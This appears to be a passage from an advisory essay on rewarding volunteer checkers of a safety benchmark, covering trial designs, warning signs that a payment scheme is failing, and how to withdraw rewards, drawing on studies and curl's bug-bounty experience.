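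*Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) suggests choosing the trial design that comes closest to what people would experience if everyone had the new scheme. Here, that could mean paying for all new items in randomly chosen fortnights and none in the others. Checkers might then save their effort for paid fortnights, so the organiser should keep the schedule secret and exclude data from the first few days after each switch. Whichever design she uses, she should also track how many items people check each month across the whole project.

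For this benchmark, the best plan is probably to test paid checks on items in the first year and look for partners to test recognition. The organiser should tell contributors that the project is trying out rewards, because people in a community this small would probably notice a secret experiment and resent it.

### Signs that a scheme is failing

Before launch, the organiser writes down what would make her step in. One trigger is an acceptance rate that stays at half its usual level for two months. Curl ended its bounty only after false reports had taken up a lot of its maintainers' time and worn down their morale.

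A fall in unpaid work is another warning sign. Volunteers normally do about 40 checks a quarter, so if they do only 20 after payments begin, the maintainer should ask them why. They may feel undervalued, or they may have taken paid batches instead. If people stop as soon as they qualify for co-authorship, they are treating the threshold as a target. If paid checkers approve items with known faults, she should stop sending them work before she looks at anything else. She should also count answers to newcomers every quarter, because nobody's job depends on giving them and a drop is easy to miss.

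### Withdrawing a reward

The evidence conflicts on what happens after payments stop. Kewprasopsak, Singhapreecha and colleagues (2022), in *A long-term negative effect of monetary incentives on the participatory surveillance*, followed 67 volunteers who reported on animal health in Thailand. A project paid 49 of them about $11.50 a month, whether or not they reported. The paid volunteers averaged about 24 reports a month while the payments lasted, but ten months after the payments ended, they averaged only 6 or 7. The unpaid volunteers started lower, at about 17, and fell only slightly. However, they had all turned down the money, so they may have been more committed from the start.

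Health trials are more reassuring. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* describes reviews of 19 trials that paid people to stop smoking and nine that paid them to lose weight. After the payments ended, people who had received them did no worse than those who hadn't. But giving up smoking benefits the person who does it, while checking a benchmark mostly benefits others.

*To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how open-source projects deal with AI-written contributions, says that ending a reward has significant drawbacks and may also put off honest contributors. The organiser can reduce the risk by setting an end date at the start. If she says that paid checks will run until December and that she will review them in November, she can stop them in December without breaking a promise. She uses the reserve to pay for every batch that someone has already accepted, and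 limits new batches in the last weeks to prevent a rush. She explains why the payments are ending, keeps people's names on the public list, and asks the paid checkers whether they would like to stay on as volunteers or do less.

It also helps to change only one thing at a time. Curl ended its bounty and moved its security reports to a different website at the same time, then moved them back a month later. Reports fell during that month, but Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that the move might have been partly responsible. After a change, the organiser should keep watching for at least twelve weeks, because contributors may respond slowly. When GitHub removed its streak counters, Moldon and colleagues found that many developers gave up their streaks gradually, and those with streaks of over 200 days showed no immediate change.

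If the real problem is overload, a pause may be enough. The curl maintainers refused all security reports throughout July 2026 and used the time to rest, review other people's code and improve the documentation. Other requests piled up a little, but the maintainers cleared them soon afterwards. A safety benchmark could also stop accepting new items for a month, as long as people can still report an item that marks a dangerous answer as safe.
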